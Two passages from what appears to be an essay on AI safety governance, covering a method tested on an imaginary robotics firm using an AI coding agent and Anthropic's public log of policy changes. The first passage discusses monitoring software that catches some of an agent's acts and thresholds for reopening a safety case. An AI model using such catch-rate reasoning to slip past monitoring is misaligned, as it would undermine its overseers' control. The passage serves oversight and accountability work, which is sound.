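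The researchers tried the method on an imaginary robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its code. They found that working through it changed both the safety argument and the design of the system. They devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but didn't give them to anyone, so nobody knows whether executives would pass or whether those who did would decide better. A reviewer can still use the idea. Before an executive signs the record in the example, the reviewer can ask what the executive would conclude if the software caught three of the next 100 acts. Someone who has understood the record will say that three is fewer than the five needed to reopen the case, but that a catch rate of 3 per cent would more than pay for the software, so the company may have set that threshold too high.

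Publishing the record exposes a company to criticism, but it also lets outsiders notice patterns. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its policy. In the October 2024 entry, the company admits that it finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The new policy extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, which Anthropic said would avoid rushed work. Because Anthropic published the old rule, the breach and the reason for the change, readers can judge whether to accept that explanation or suspect that the company relaxed the rule because it had broken it.
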